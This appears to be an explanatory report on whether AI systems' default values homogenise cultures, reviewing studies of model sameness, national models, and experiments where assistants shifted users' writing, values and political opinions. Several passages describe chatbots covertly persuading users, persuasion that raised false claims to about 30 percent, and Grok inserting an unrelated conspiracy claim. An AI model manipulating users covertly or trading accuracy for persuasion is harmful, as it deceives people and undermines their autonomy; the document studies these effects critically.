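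*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared prompts in English and in local languages for seven countries and found nearly equal average scores for cultural sensitivity, 47.54 and 47.48 percent. Models did slightly better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, with differences of about one to six points. The paper suggests that English may work as well because travel writing and academic studies in English contain much of the detailed commentary on non-European countries. If so, a model's knowledge of Halvia may come mainly from foreigners' descriptions.

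*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), by contrast, found that language could significantly steer models toward a country's opinions. But it found a good match for only a few countries, and a model can move closer to a country's opinions and still differ greatly from them.

### How alike models from different companies are

If suppliers' models differed enough, Halvia could look for one that suited it. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested how much models differ by asking 105 of them for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." They answered "oak" 95 percent of the time. Asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. In 28 of 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses.

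Parikh scored each answer by how surprising it was, given what the other models said:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that are the same).

An answer scores 1 bit if it accounts for half of the other models' answers, and 3 bits if it accounts for an eighth. Models from the leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits and models from Chinese labs averaged 1.59. American models made up half the panel, so the Chinese models were nearly as close as the American models to a largely American consensus.

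The training text doesn't fully explain this. Only 14 of the 96 winning answers were the most common word in their category in ordinary writing. Parikh also examined three families of models whose developers had published versions from different stages of training. The largest step toward the shared answers came when developers trained the model to imitate examples of good replies, and later stages changed little. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites many studies that also trace most of the narrowing to the stages after the model has learned to predict text. The sameness seems to come partly from how companies carry out these later stages, which a country with the right skills could do differently.

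Researchers disagree about how far the sameness extends to longer answers. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind". When they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, the answers seemed to form only two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, but a weaver appeared in only 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. There were also many rarer images, such as a candle or a glacier.

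Schaeffer and colleagues mainly objected that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will always look more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. The group used a harder test, comparing answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs still counted as similar by the original study's standard. The original pairs met that standard two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

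*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, answers from two different models averaged 0.750 and answers from two different people averaged 0.657. Two answers from the same model scored 0.857, so changing models recovers some variety. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, where the reverse was true.

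The comparison has weaknesses. It used only about three human answers per prompt, and the models wrote about four times as much as the people. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the reason a single model repeats itself, but they didn't check whether length explains the similarity between models. They also found that a model's answers tended to be more uniform, relative to people's, in languages it handled well. The Halvians' tutor might therefore give more uniform answers as its Halvian improves.

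Models that share a favourite tree or metaphor may still differ in their moral values. The evidence about values comes from the audits, which cover fewer models but also suggest that the models are alike. The ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* had very similar profiles wherever they came from, with fairly neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance.

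### Chinese and Western models

Some studies do find a national difference. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a short workshop paper, reports that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models favour harmony. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier comparison by Karinshak and colleagues, who used open-ended questions and found similarities as well as systematic differences that reflected where the models came from.

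Other studies find that Chinese models do not closely reflect Chinese culture. Two of the eight models in *The American Ghost in the Machine* came from China, but none of the eight matched Chinese survey answers well, even when told to answer as Chinese people. That study relied on Hofstede's dimensions, so its distances are uncertain. *The Culture Within* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether a model's answers fit the documented norms of different countries. When models wrote freely and had no information about the local norm, they did better for English-speaking countries than for others. The gap was 21.8 percentage points for Meta's Llama, 26.3 for Google's Gemma and 23.6 for Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes. When the models chose from a list instead, the gaps were much smaller, at 7.9, −1.4 and 11.2 points respectively.

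These results could be consistent if Chinese developers change their models' political answers but not their everyday advice. They have a legal reason to control what their models say about Chinese politics. *LLMs and Cultural Values* summarizes an earlier study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that Western models favoured Western political values more than Chinese models did. No law gives developers a similar reason to change everyday advice, and Chinese and American models are trained on much of the same internet data. If Halvia changed suppliers, its tutor might describe the Chinese government quite differently but still give the girl similar advice about her grandmother. This is a guess, because the advice study included no Chinese model.

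A model's country of origin does affect its cultural knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared how well models answered questions about a local culture in the local language and in English translation. Chinese models improved more than other models when the questions were in Chinese, and the pattern was similar for French models in French and Emirati models in Arabic. A model can have information about a custom without recommending it, but an AI tutor with no information about the district councils can't account for them in its advice.

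### National models on foreign foundations

Governments use the phrase "sovereign AI" for computers on their own soil, services run under their own law, and models trained on their own texts. Of these, only the training has much effect on a model's default values, since a foreign model gives the same answers wherever it runs.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 survey of this market from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that the big American companies' packages increase a country's control over its data and computers, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies". Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips, has helped to set up AI data centres in 25 countries. OpenAI has 18 national partnerships, six of which cover only education. It offers to adapt its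 models to local languages and cultures, but the customer can't inspect or alter the underlying system. A Halvian education ministry that joined the programme would get a tutor much like the one the twelve-year-old already has, with some adjustments.

Smaller companies sell models made for a particular country. Sahabat-AI serves Indonesia, Awarri serves Nigeria, and India's government chose Sarvam AI to develop the country's first home-grown base model, a general model that developers can turn into more specialized ones. Sarvam trains its models mainly on Indian data, but the dominant approach, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, is to adapt American models that anyone may download. They recommend that countries accept some dependence while widening their choices, partly through such models. Tabassi (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, similarly recommends managing dependence through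 alliances.

The Stanford institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. These ties are a reason for caution about the researchers' advice to accept some dependence, which suits those companies. They are little reason to doubt the finding about dependence, because it undercuts what the companies' salespeople promise.

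The dependence has already had consequences. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes to restrict two of its most capable models to American citizens, according to Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*. Anthropic withdrew them worldwide instead. They were unavailable for 19 days, according to theCUBE Research's *Ecosystem Lock-Up*. The scenario rules out such cut-offs, so culture would be Halvia's main reason to build its own model.

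A national model can be built on another country's model. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops the SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia, and has built some of them on American models and others on China's Qwen. According to *The Culture Within*, Qwen handles the norms of English-speaking countries better than those of other countries, so a Singaporean model built on it can start with the same leaning. Further training on regional text will improve the model's Malay or Thai, but may not remove that cultural leaning.

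Yao and colleagues come closest to testing whether a regional model fits local values better. They compared the answers of ordinary models, regional models and models fine-tuned on cultural data with those of the people they had recruited in the four countries. Telling a model to play a member of the culture improved the match for all three kinds. Even then, every kind fell well short of a small random group of people from that country, so regional training alone evidently isn't enough to match local values.

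A study of a narrower subject, climate change, is more encouraging. Peter and colleagues found that a model specially trained on climate questions could preserve a broader range of solutions. A model specially trained on Halvian life might do the same for Halvian ideas, but its developers would have to resist filling gaps in the Halvian text with translations from English.

### Telling a model whose values to follow

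Telling an existing AI model what you value often helps it reflect those values, so a defender of foreign AI could argue that Halvia doesn't need its own model. In Tao and colleagues' study, naming a country in the prompt brought the later GPT models closer to that country's values in 71 to 81 percent of cases. But such instructions can also fail. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, every model told to answer as French people moved closer to the United States.

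Telling a model the relevant value works better than naming only a country. In *The Culture Within*, adding the value to the country's name corrected just over half of Llama's and Gemma's partly suitable answers and 71.7 percent of Qwen's. When the researchers stated a norm that contradicted the real one, most answers were wrong. The models mostly followed what they were told, so a user has to describe the culture correctly to get suitable advice.

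Steering also leaves the work to the people whom the defaults suit least. Unlike an American teenager, who can simply ask her question, a Halvian teenager has to realize that the advice reflects somebody else's assumptions, work out which of her own values are missing, and put them into words. None of these studies measured how many people do this.

Some assistants remember earlier conversations and adapt to each user without being asked. This saves a Halvian effort and may suit her better than any national profile. But a quarrel over land or the care of a grandmother involves other people with their own expectations, and Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences can't settle what is appropriate in such cases. For example, a tutor that has adapted only to what the girl likes may have no information about what her family thinks she owes them.

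The ministry could spare everyone this work by writing one instruction for every tutor in the country. This would cost little, require no new model and probably bring the advice closer to Halvian values. But the ministry would have to decide what those values are, and the model would fill in whatever the instruction left out. In Yao and colleagues' data, models playing members of a culture matched what people thought their community expected more closely than what those people personally believed. The models also matched adults under 45 better than older adults and, in Singapore, matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

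The models' picture of a country may also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four leading models, one of them Chinese, with several waves of survey data on 40 countries, and found that the models were accurate about differences between countries but unreliable about changes over time. A tutor playing a Halvian might tell the girl that a granddaughter's place is at home, years after most Halvian families had privately stopped believing it.

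Models playing members of a culture also disagreed with one another less than real people from that culture do. If every country steered its tutors this way, the advice could differ sharply between countries but hardly at all between families in the same country. A Halvian girl who wanted to leave would hear from her tutor that Halvians don't do that, and the fixation index would still be high.

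## What AI systems do to their users' writing, values and opinions

The tutor could recommend independence every evening without weakening the girl's attachment to her grandmother, because people ignore much of the advice they ask for. Researchers can test whether a model's default values reach its users by deciding at random who uses it. With television, they had to rely on accidents such as a hill that blocked the signal or a late cable connection.

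Different experiments use different questionnaires, so researchers often express their results in a common unit called d:

d = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, the average person who used AI scores higher than about 69 percent of those who didn't. If d is 0.1, the figure is 54 percent.

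### Writing with a model's suggestions

Wording is probably the easiest thing for AI to change, since people can adopt a phrase without believing anything new. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026).

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested whether AI suggestions make people from different countries write more alike. They asked 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States to write four short texts each in English. Participants wrote one text each about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of the 118 participants, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words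 at a time in grey type, which they could accept by pressing the tab key or ignore by continuing to type.

To compare the texts, Agarwal and colleagues used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two texts is

(sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of the first list × length of the second),

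where "length" means the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical texts score 1. The lists in this study had 3,072 numbers each.

The average similarity between an Indian text and an American text on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with AI, an effect size (d) of 0.44.

That rise may only mean that everyone's writing became blander, because the suggestions also made texts by people from the same country more alike. To test whether the national difference shrank, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to identify each author's country from the text. It was correct for 90.6 percent of the texts written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Labeling every email "Indian" would have scored 55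 percent, because 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. With AI, the program could find almost no difference between Indians' and Americans' requests for leave.

AI moved Indians' writing toward the way Americans write unaided (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing toward the way Indians write unaided (d = 0.12).

Indians who wrote about Diwali, the festival of lights, without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi. Those who wrote with AI were more likely to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would fit almost any festival. Descriptions of biryani written with AI left out its regional varieties and side dishes and called it "rich" and "aromatic". Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

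However, people mostly kept their own choices. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly differed, at 3 of 24 without AI and 5 of 36 with it. Sushi, which the model also often suggested, appeared in no essays without AI and three with it. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54 percent without AI and 44 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Typically, Indians using AI still wrote about an Indian festival, but in words that a foreigner might have used.

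The Indian participants had a good reason to accept the suggestions, because they finished 35 percent faster with AI. The model supplied about half of their text, compared with 42 percent of the Americans' text. But the Indians had to correct the suggestions more often and gained less speed from each one they accepted. A Halvian civil servant facing a deadline to finish a bill is in much the same position.

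The experiment has several weaknesses. It was small, and its Indian participants came from an international website for paid studies, so they may know American culture better than most Indians do. Agarwal and colleagues treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations although only 118 people wrote the texts, which makes the rise in similarity look more certain than it is. The model dates from 2024, and newer models may suggest Christmas less often. Users also can't tell an autocomplete tool to write like an Indian, as they can with a chatbot.

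### Whether similar words mean similar ideas

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that the damage goes beyond style. They cite research in which AI polishing made it harder to tell an author's politics, personality, age or gender from a text. They write that books and search engines also spread standard ideas, but readers still have to absorb those ideas and apply them in their own way, whereas a language model can do the reasoning for its users and produce a finished argument. Sourati and colleagues expect people to reason more alike if millions of them take their arguments from the same few models.

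This is hard to test in prose because style and ideas are difficult to separate. It is easier in computer code, since two programs can use the same variable names but work quite differently. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors try to solve the same data problem.

Programmers often have to choose an arbitrary number, called a seed, to make random steps repeatable. Many pick 42 as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent when OpenAI released ChatGPT to 91.9 percent by May 2026. The programs' literal wording also became more alike, particularly variable names and the routine commands for loading and plotting data. But Burtch measured the programs' approach to the problem with embeddings designed for code and found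 no such change over time.

His explanation is that people decide what they care about and leave the rest to the model. A competitor chooses the method, because the method wins the contest, and lets the assistant pick the seed. This seems right, and it also explains why the Indian writers kept their festivals but not their phrasing. But it is only reassuring where people know what they care about. The Halvian civil servant wants the bill to settle quarrels over land, and may not have thought about whether a tribunal or the elders should do it. If he leaves that to the assistant, the assistant chooses the institution in the bill.

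Kaggle also rewards people for doing something different, which a ministry rarely does. When Burtch compared contests with more and less AI use, submissions in the contests with more AI were also slightly more alike in approach, though the difference was about half as large as for wording. His evidence therefore better supports a difference of degree between form and content than a clean separation.

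Some apparent convergence is a measurement error. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives on one Reddit forum had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT. They cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and, separately, to their first 150. The average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, although the writers and subjects were the same. That gap is eight times the increase Liu had originally reported. When they replaced every comment with a random one of equal length, 81 percent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The difference disappeared once they properly accounted for length.

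Liu and Shu then reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenization with embeddings. The risk that text length distorts the results is greatest when researchers compare different periods, because the length of people's posts changes over time, or use embeddings from a model that wasn't trained to judge similarity. Agarwal and colleagues did neither, and their four groups wrote texts of similar length. Burtch's data cover several years, so a change in the length of programs could have hidden some convergence in approach or exaggerated the convergence in wording.

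The warning doesn't rule out homogenization. Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known experiment in which people who received an AI's idea for a short story wrote stories that were more alike, and they found the same effect. They also found that a popular correction for faulty embeddings can reverse a genuine result. Their corrected figures for Reddit showed conservatives and liberals growing more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and then stopping.

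### Values that shift for one conversation

When the girl asks about the scholarship, a cautious tutor might lay out the considerations on each side and let her decide. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether even that kind of help changes what people value.

The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one at a time, and asked them to write advice to the person in each. In one, a 23-year-old who pays half his family's rent and looks after a younger sibling with a learning disability wants to move two hours away. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help with the reasoning but never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody had AI help with the first or third dilemma.

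After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, from which Rahman and colleagues calculated a score:

personal focus = average rating of personal values − average rating of social values.

Personal values include achievement, power and independence, while social values include tradition, security and care for others. The ratings run from 1 to 6. At the start, people in every group rated social values slightly higher than personal ones.

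Talking to a model moved people toward personal focus. Their scores on this measure rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, compared with people who only read the summary. With a standard deviation of 0.84, the effect sizes (d) were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Most of the change came from people giving more weight to achievement and power. They rated care for others about as highly as before. How much people liked or trusted the model did not predict how far they moved.

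The effect had disappeared by the third dilemma, which suggests the conversation brought certain values to mind for a while without changing what people believe in. But people often ask for advice just before they decide something, so even a brief effect can change a lasting decision. For example, a girl who puts herself first for one evening can accept a scholarship that takes her abroad for four years.

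Those who talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma, so extra thought may explain part of the shift. The participants were advising strangers, while the girl is asking about her own grandmother, which could make her more resistant or keep her talking to the tutor for longer.

The participants moved in the same direction but did not become detectably more alike in which values they put first or in the advice they wrote. In their advice, they used words and ideas from their own conversations, which differed from person to person. By the third dilemma, however, people who had talked to a model varied less than the comparison group in how sharply they ranked some values above others, partly because the comparison group had come to vary more. With only 200 participants, the study could have missed a modest convergence.

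A model could change people in both Halvia and the dominant power without making the two societies more alike. Suppose the average personal focus is −1.0 in Halvia and −0.2 in the dominant power. If a model raises everyone's score by 0.4, the averages become −0.6 and 0.2, and the gap stays at 0.8. If it instead moves everyone halfway toward its own score of 0.4, the averages become −0.3 and 0.1, and the gap shrinks to 0.4. Rahman and colleagues' participants all came from one country, so their results can't show which of the two would happen between countries.

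### Assistants that take a side

The thinking partners in that experiment were instructed to stay neutral, but researchers have also tested opinionated assistants. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one answer, which affected both what they wrote and the views they reported afterwards.

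In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two more experiments on a total of 2,582 people. In the first, an autocomplete tool suggested text in favour of standardized tests in schools. People who wrote with the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The views of a third group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

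Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of people with the tool who never accepted a suggestion, so the explanation may not be only that people come to believe what they have written. Perhaps those who accepted nothing still read the suggestions and argued with them in their heads. The researchers say their experiments can't identify the cause.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified crops and fracking. This time the researchers had asked people for their opinions weeks beforehand, so they could see that those opinions changed. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced. This suggests that labeling foreign AI may not protect Halvians, although a warning beside each suggestion may work better than one at the start.

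Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that one biased model could move public opinion on a policy if most of a country wrote with it. But the researchers chose the biases in these experiments and made them consistent. An ordinary assistant's default values are likely to be weaker and to vary by subject. The researchers also didn't check weeks later whether participants still held their new opinions.

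Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgment. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Participants also discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

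When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to influence them. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less.

The paper's abstract reports very large effects, with d as high as 2.07, but these compare people's ratings with their own earlier ones. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the effect was 0.18 straight after the conversation and 0.41 two weeks later. This difference could partly or wholly reflect ratings drifting back towards the average. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between, and unusually low ratings tend to rise. The other chatbot always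 pushed ratings in the direction they would drift anyway, while the neutral condition averaged high and low ratings together, so the two drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a larger experiment that chose the direction at random would be more convincing.

### Political persuasion

The largest experiments concern politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes. They rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further toward that position than a control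 group did.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points and that about 30 percent of the resulting factual claims would be false, compared with 16 percent on average.

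One month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, whereas the shift in values vanished within one task. People may remember a fact that supports an opinion for longer than a mood lasts. The models in the two studies also had different goals. The Halvian tutor falls somewhere between them because it isn't instructed to persuade anyone but does recommend things.

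Hackenburg and colleagues also provide some evidence that models pull people toward a position. Participants who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because someone who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can move only five points further. If societies behaved like individuals, those furthest from a model's default values would move most, and the gaps between societies would shrink.

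Three studies from 2026 extend these results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that every model tested changed opinions on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. That comparison favours the AI, because the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't answer questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made a fairer comparison by having both people and AI argue in text, and the AI was still more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that AI affected what people did as well as what they thought.

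### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers set the topics of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

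The single open conversation had an effect size (d) of 0.36, about ten times that of eight weeks of hidden persuasion, whose effect of 0.034 was barely distinguishable from zero. The conversation moved 21 percent of people on support for a $1,500 monthly payment, while the hidden campaign moved 1 percent.

The main obstacle was that people seldom talked about anything related to basic income. It came up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. Velez and colleagues used the method that Kern and Hainmueller had applied to East German television to estimate the effect on those who did encounter an argument. Being in the group raised the share who encountered one by 51 percentage points, so dividing the average effect of being in the group, 0.034,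 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07. That is still far below 0.36, so a passing mention of about 54 words seems to have much less effect than a proper argument.

People who used the persuasive version were also a little more likely to call the chatbot biased and a little less willing to keep using it. A company that gave its customers such a chatbot would risk losing some of them.

The table compares the results. Where possible, it gives each shift as a share of the scale's full length, because half a point is a larger shift on a five-point scale than on a nine-point one.

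| Study | Participants | What the AI did | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 118, India and United States | Suggested phrases | Similarity between countries rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44) | Not measured |
| Rahman and colleagues | 200, United States | Discussed a dilemma without recommending anything | 3–4% of the scale (d = 0.37–0.51) | Gone by the next task |
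| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | 1,485 | Suggested phrases that favoured one side | About 12% | Not measured |
| Teng and colleagues | 53, Hong Kong | Argued for a different moral judgment | 6% toward leniency, 16% toward strictness | Still present after two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977, Britain | Argued for a political position | 9% | 36–42% of the effect left after a month |
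| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | 1,406, United States | Argued against the person's view | 12% (d = 0.36) | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | 2,566, United States | Slipped in arguments over eight weeks | 1% (d = 0.03) | Not measured |

How much an AI system influences its users depends less on the model than on whether the subject comes up and whether the model argues about it at length. This is more reassuring about propaganda than about default values. A company that wants to promote one policy has to wait until a user raises a related subject, but default values about family, ambition and duty apply whenever a user asks what to do with their life.

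Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to her situation. During the first four weeks, they asked all participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which took a favourable view of it with some of them. The favourable version had an effect size (d) of 0.17, which fell to 0.10 three weeks later. When people discuss a subject with an assistant they use every week, its slant can have a modest effect that lasts for weeks.

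The open conversation had, if anything, less effect on participants with stronger views, though this depended on how the researchers calculated it. Their results don't support the idea that people who start further from the model's position move further toward it. The evidence for a pull toward that position is therefore mixed, even among people in the same country.

### Influence campaigns across borders

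In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball or sinus treatment. Velez and colleagues use the episode to introduce their experiment. It was not a foreign government's campaign, and it was so clumsy that users could easily notice it, but it showed that a change to one American chatbot can put a claim about another country into conversations anywhere.

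Governments that run covert campaigns abroad don't usually control the chatbots that their targets use. They can use AI to write articles and comments and to invent false identities, but getting people to read the material is now harder than making it persuasive. By Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved its readers by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. They also trained a small, publicly downloadable model to be at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so even a poor government could afford the writing.

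Finding readers is harder. The participants in these experiments were paid to read the message, whereas most people scroll past a stranger's post about foreign policy. The number of posts and accounts a campaign produces is also a poor guide to its influence, since thousands of articles can fail to change anyone's mind and a single forged document can change an election. To measure influence, researchers would need to know who saw the material and what they would have believed without it, which a covert campaign is designed to hide.

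In the scenario, the dominant power's companies already run the tutor, the office assistant and the search engine, so it wouldn't need false identities to influence users. The companies could in principle change all three products' answers about a Halvian land reform overnight. The eight-week experiment suggests that a few discreet insertions would achieve little. More forceful arguments would work better, but users and outside auditors would notice them more easily.

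### Longer trials in more countries

The longest treatment in these experiments lasted eight weeks, and no participant was a child who had learned from an AI tutor since the age of six. Only Agarwal and colleagues compared people from two countries, and their participants wrote just four short texts. Most of the other evidence comes from Americans and Britons, whose values are already fairly close to the models'. Halvians might move further because their values start further from the models', or less because the advice seems foreign to them.

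A better trial would run for several years in several countries, with some schools chosen at random to receive the tutor first. It would assign the tutor to whole schools because pupils talk to one another. If a girl without a tutor picks up its ideas from a friend who has one, comparing the two girls will miss the effect. Fijian teenagers may have picked up ideas about their bodies in this way from friends who watched television.

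The researchers would then measure the distance in values between Halvian and foreign pupils who have the tutor, and between Halvian and foreign pupils who don't:

effect on the gap = distance with the tutor − distance without it.

A negative result would mean the tutor was making the countries more alike. A result near zero would mean the gap between them was about the same, even if the tutor had changed everyone. The same pupils' answers would also show whether Halvians were becoming more like one another.

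Such a trial would be hard to sustain. Schools without the tutor would soon ask for it, and their pupils could use a chatbot at home in the meantime. After a few years, the researchers might be comparing children who use AI a lot with children who use it slightly less.

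## How small influences add up or fade over generations

Most shifts researchers have measured after people use AI are small, and some disappear by the next task. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, warns that each narrowing looks small, but together they gradually take away people's influence over their own culture. Whether that happens depends on what goes on between uses. For example, the girl hears the tutor's view every evening, but her dinners with her grandmother may weaken its influence.

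### Two pulls on one opinion

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. As in the fixation index example, 90 percent of Halvians and 10 percent of people in the dominant power think grown children should live near their parents. The AI's default matches the dominant power's opinion. Each year, contact with AI moves Halvian opinion a fraction *a* of the way toward whatever the AI expresses. Families, schools and neighbours move it a fraction *b* of the way back toward Halvian tradition, which stays at 90 percent.

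The AI may also adapt to its users. Let λ be the share of the distance between its default and current local opinion that it covers when it talks to Halvians. At λ = 0 it gives everyone the default, and at λ = 1 it agrees with each society as it finds it. The yearly change in opinion is then

a(1 − λ)(default − opinion) + b(tradition − opinion).

Opinion stops moving when the two pulls cancel. At that point, the share of the original difference between two societies that survives is

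b / (b + a(1 − λ)).

| AI's pull (a) | Tradition's pull (b) | Adaptation (λ) | Difference that survives | Halvians who still agree | Fixation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 80% | 74% | 0.42 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 20% | 26% | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |

The fixation index starts at 0.64. Opinion moves halfway to its resting point in about seven years in the first two rows and about seventeen years in the third.

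The surviving difference depends on how strong the AI's pull is relative to the pull back, so the absolute size of the AI's pull matters less than it might seem. If the AI's pull (a) were 0.002 and the pull back (b) were 0.0005, the surviving difference would still be 20 percent, but reaching that level would take forty times as long. With no pull back, even a tiny influence eventually removes the whole difference.

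Adaptation weakens the AI's pull on opinion but doesn't reverse earlier changes. If a less adaptable tutor has already brought Halvian opinion down to 50 percent, a perfectly adaptable one will adapt to that level, so any recovery has to come from b.

The model also leaves out anything that makes societies more different. Societies' values actually moved apart for forty years while American films and websites spread. Societies come up with new ideas, and they sometimes turn against an outsider's culture, as some Croatian villagers did. The surviving share is therefore how much of the difference would remain under AI if nothing else were creating new differences.

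### A tradition that drifts

Halvia's tradition will itself change, because in sixty years the twelve-year-old will be a grandmother, and what she remembers as the Halvian way will include some of the tutor's advice. The assumption most favourable to Halvia is that the tradition stays fixed.

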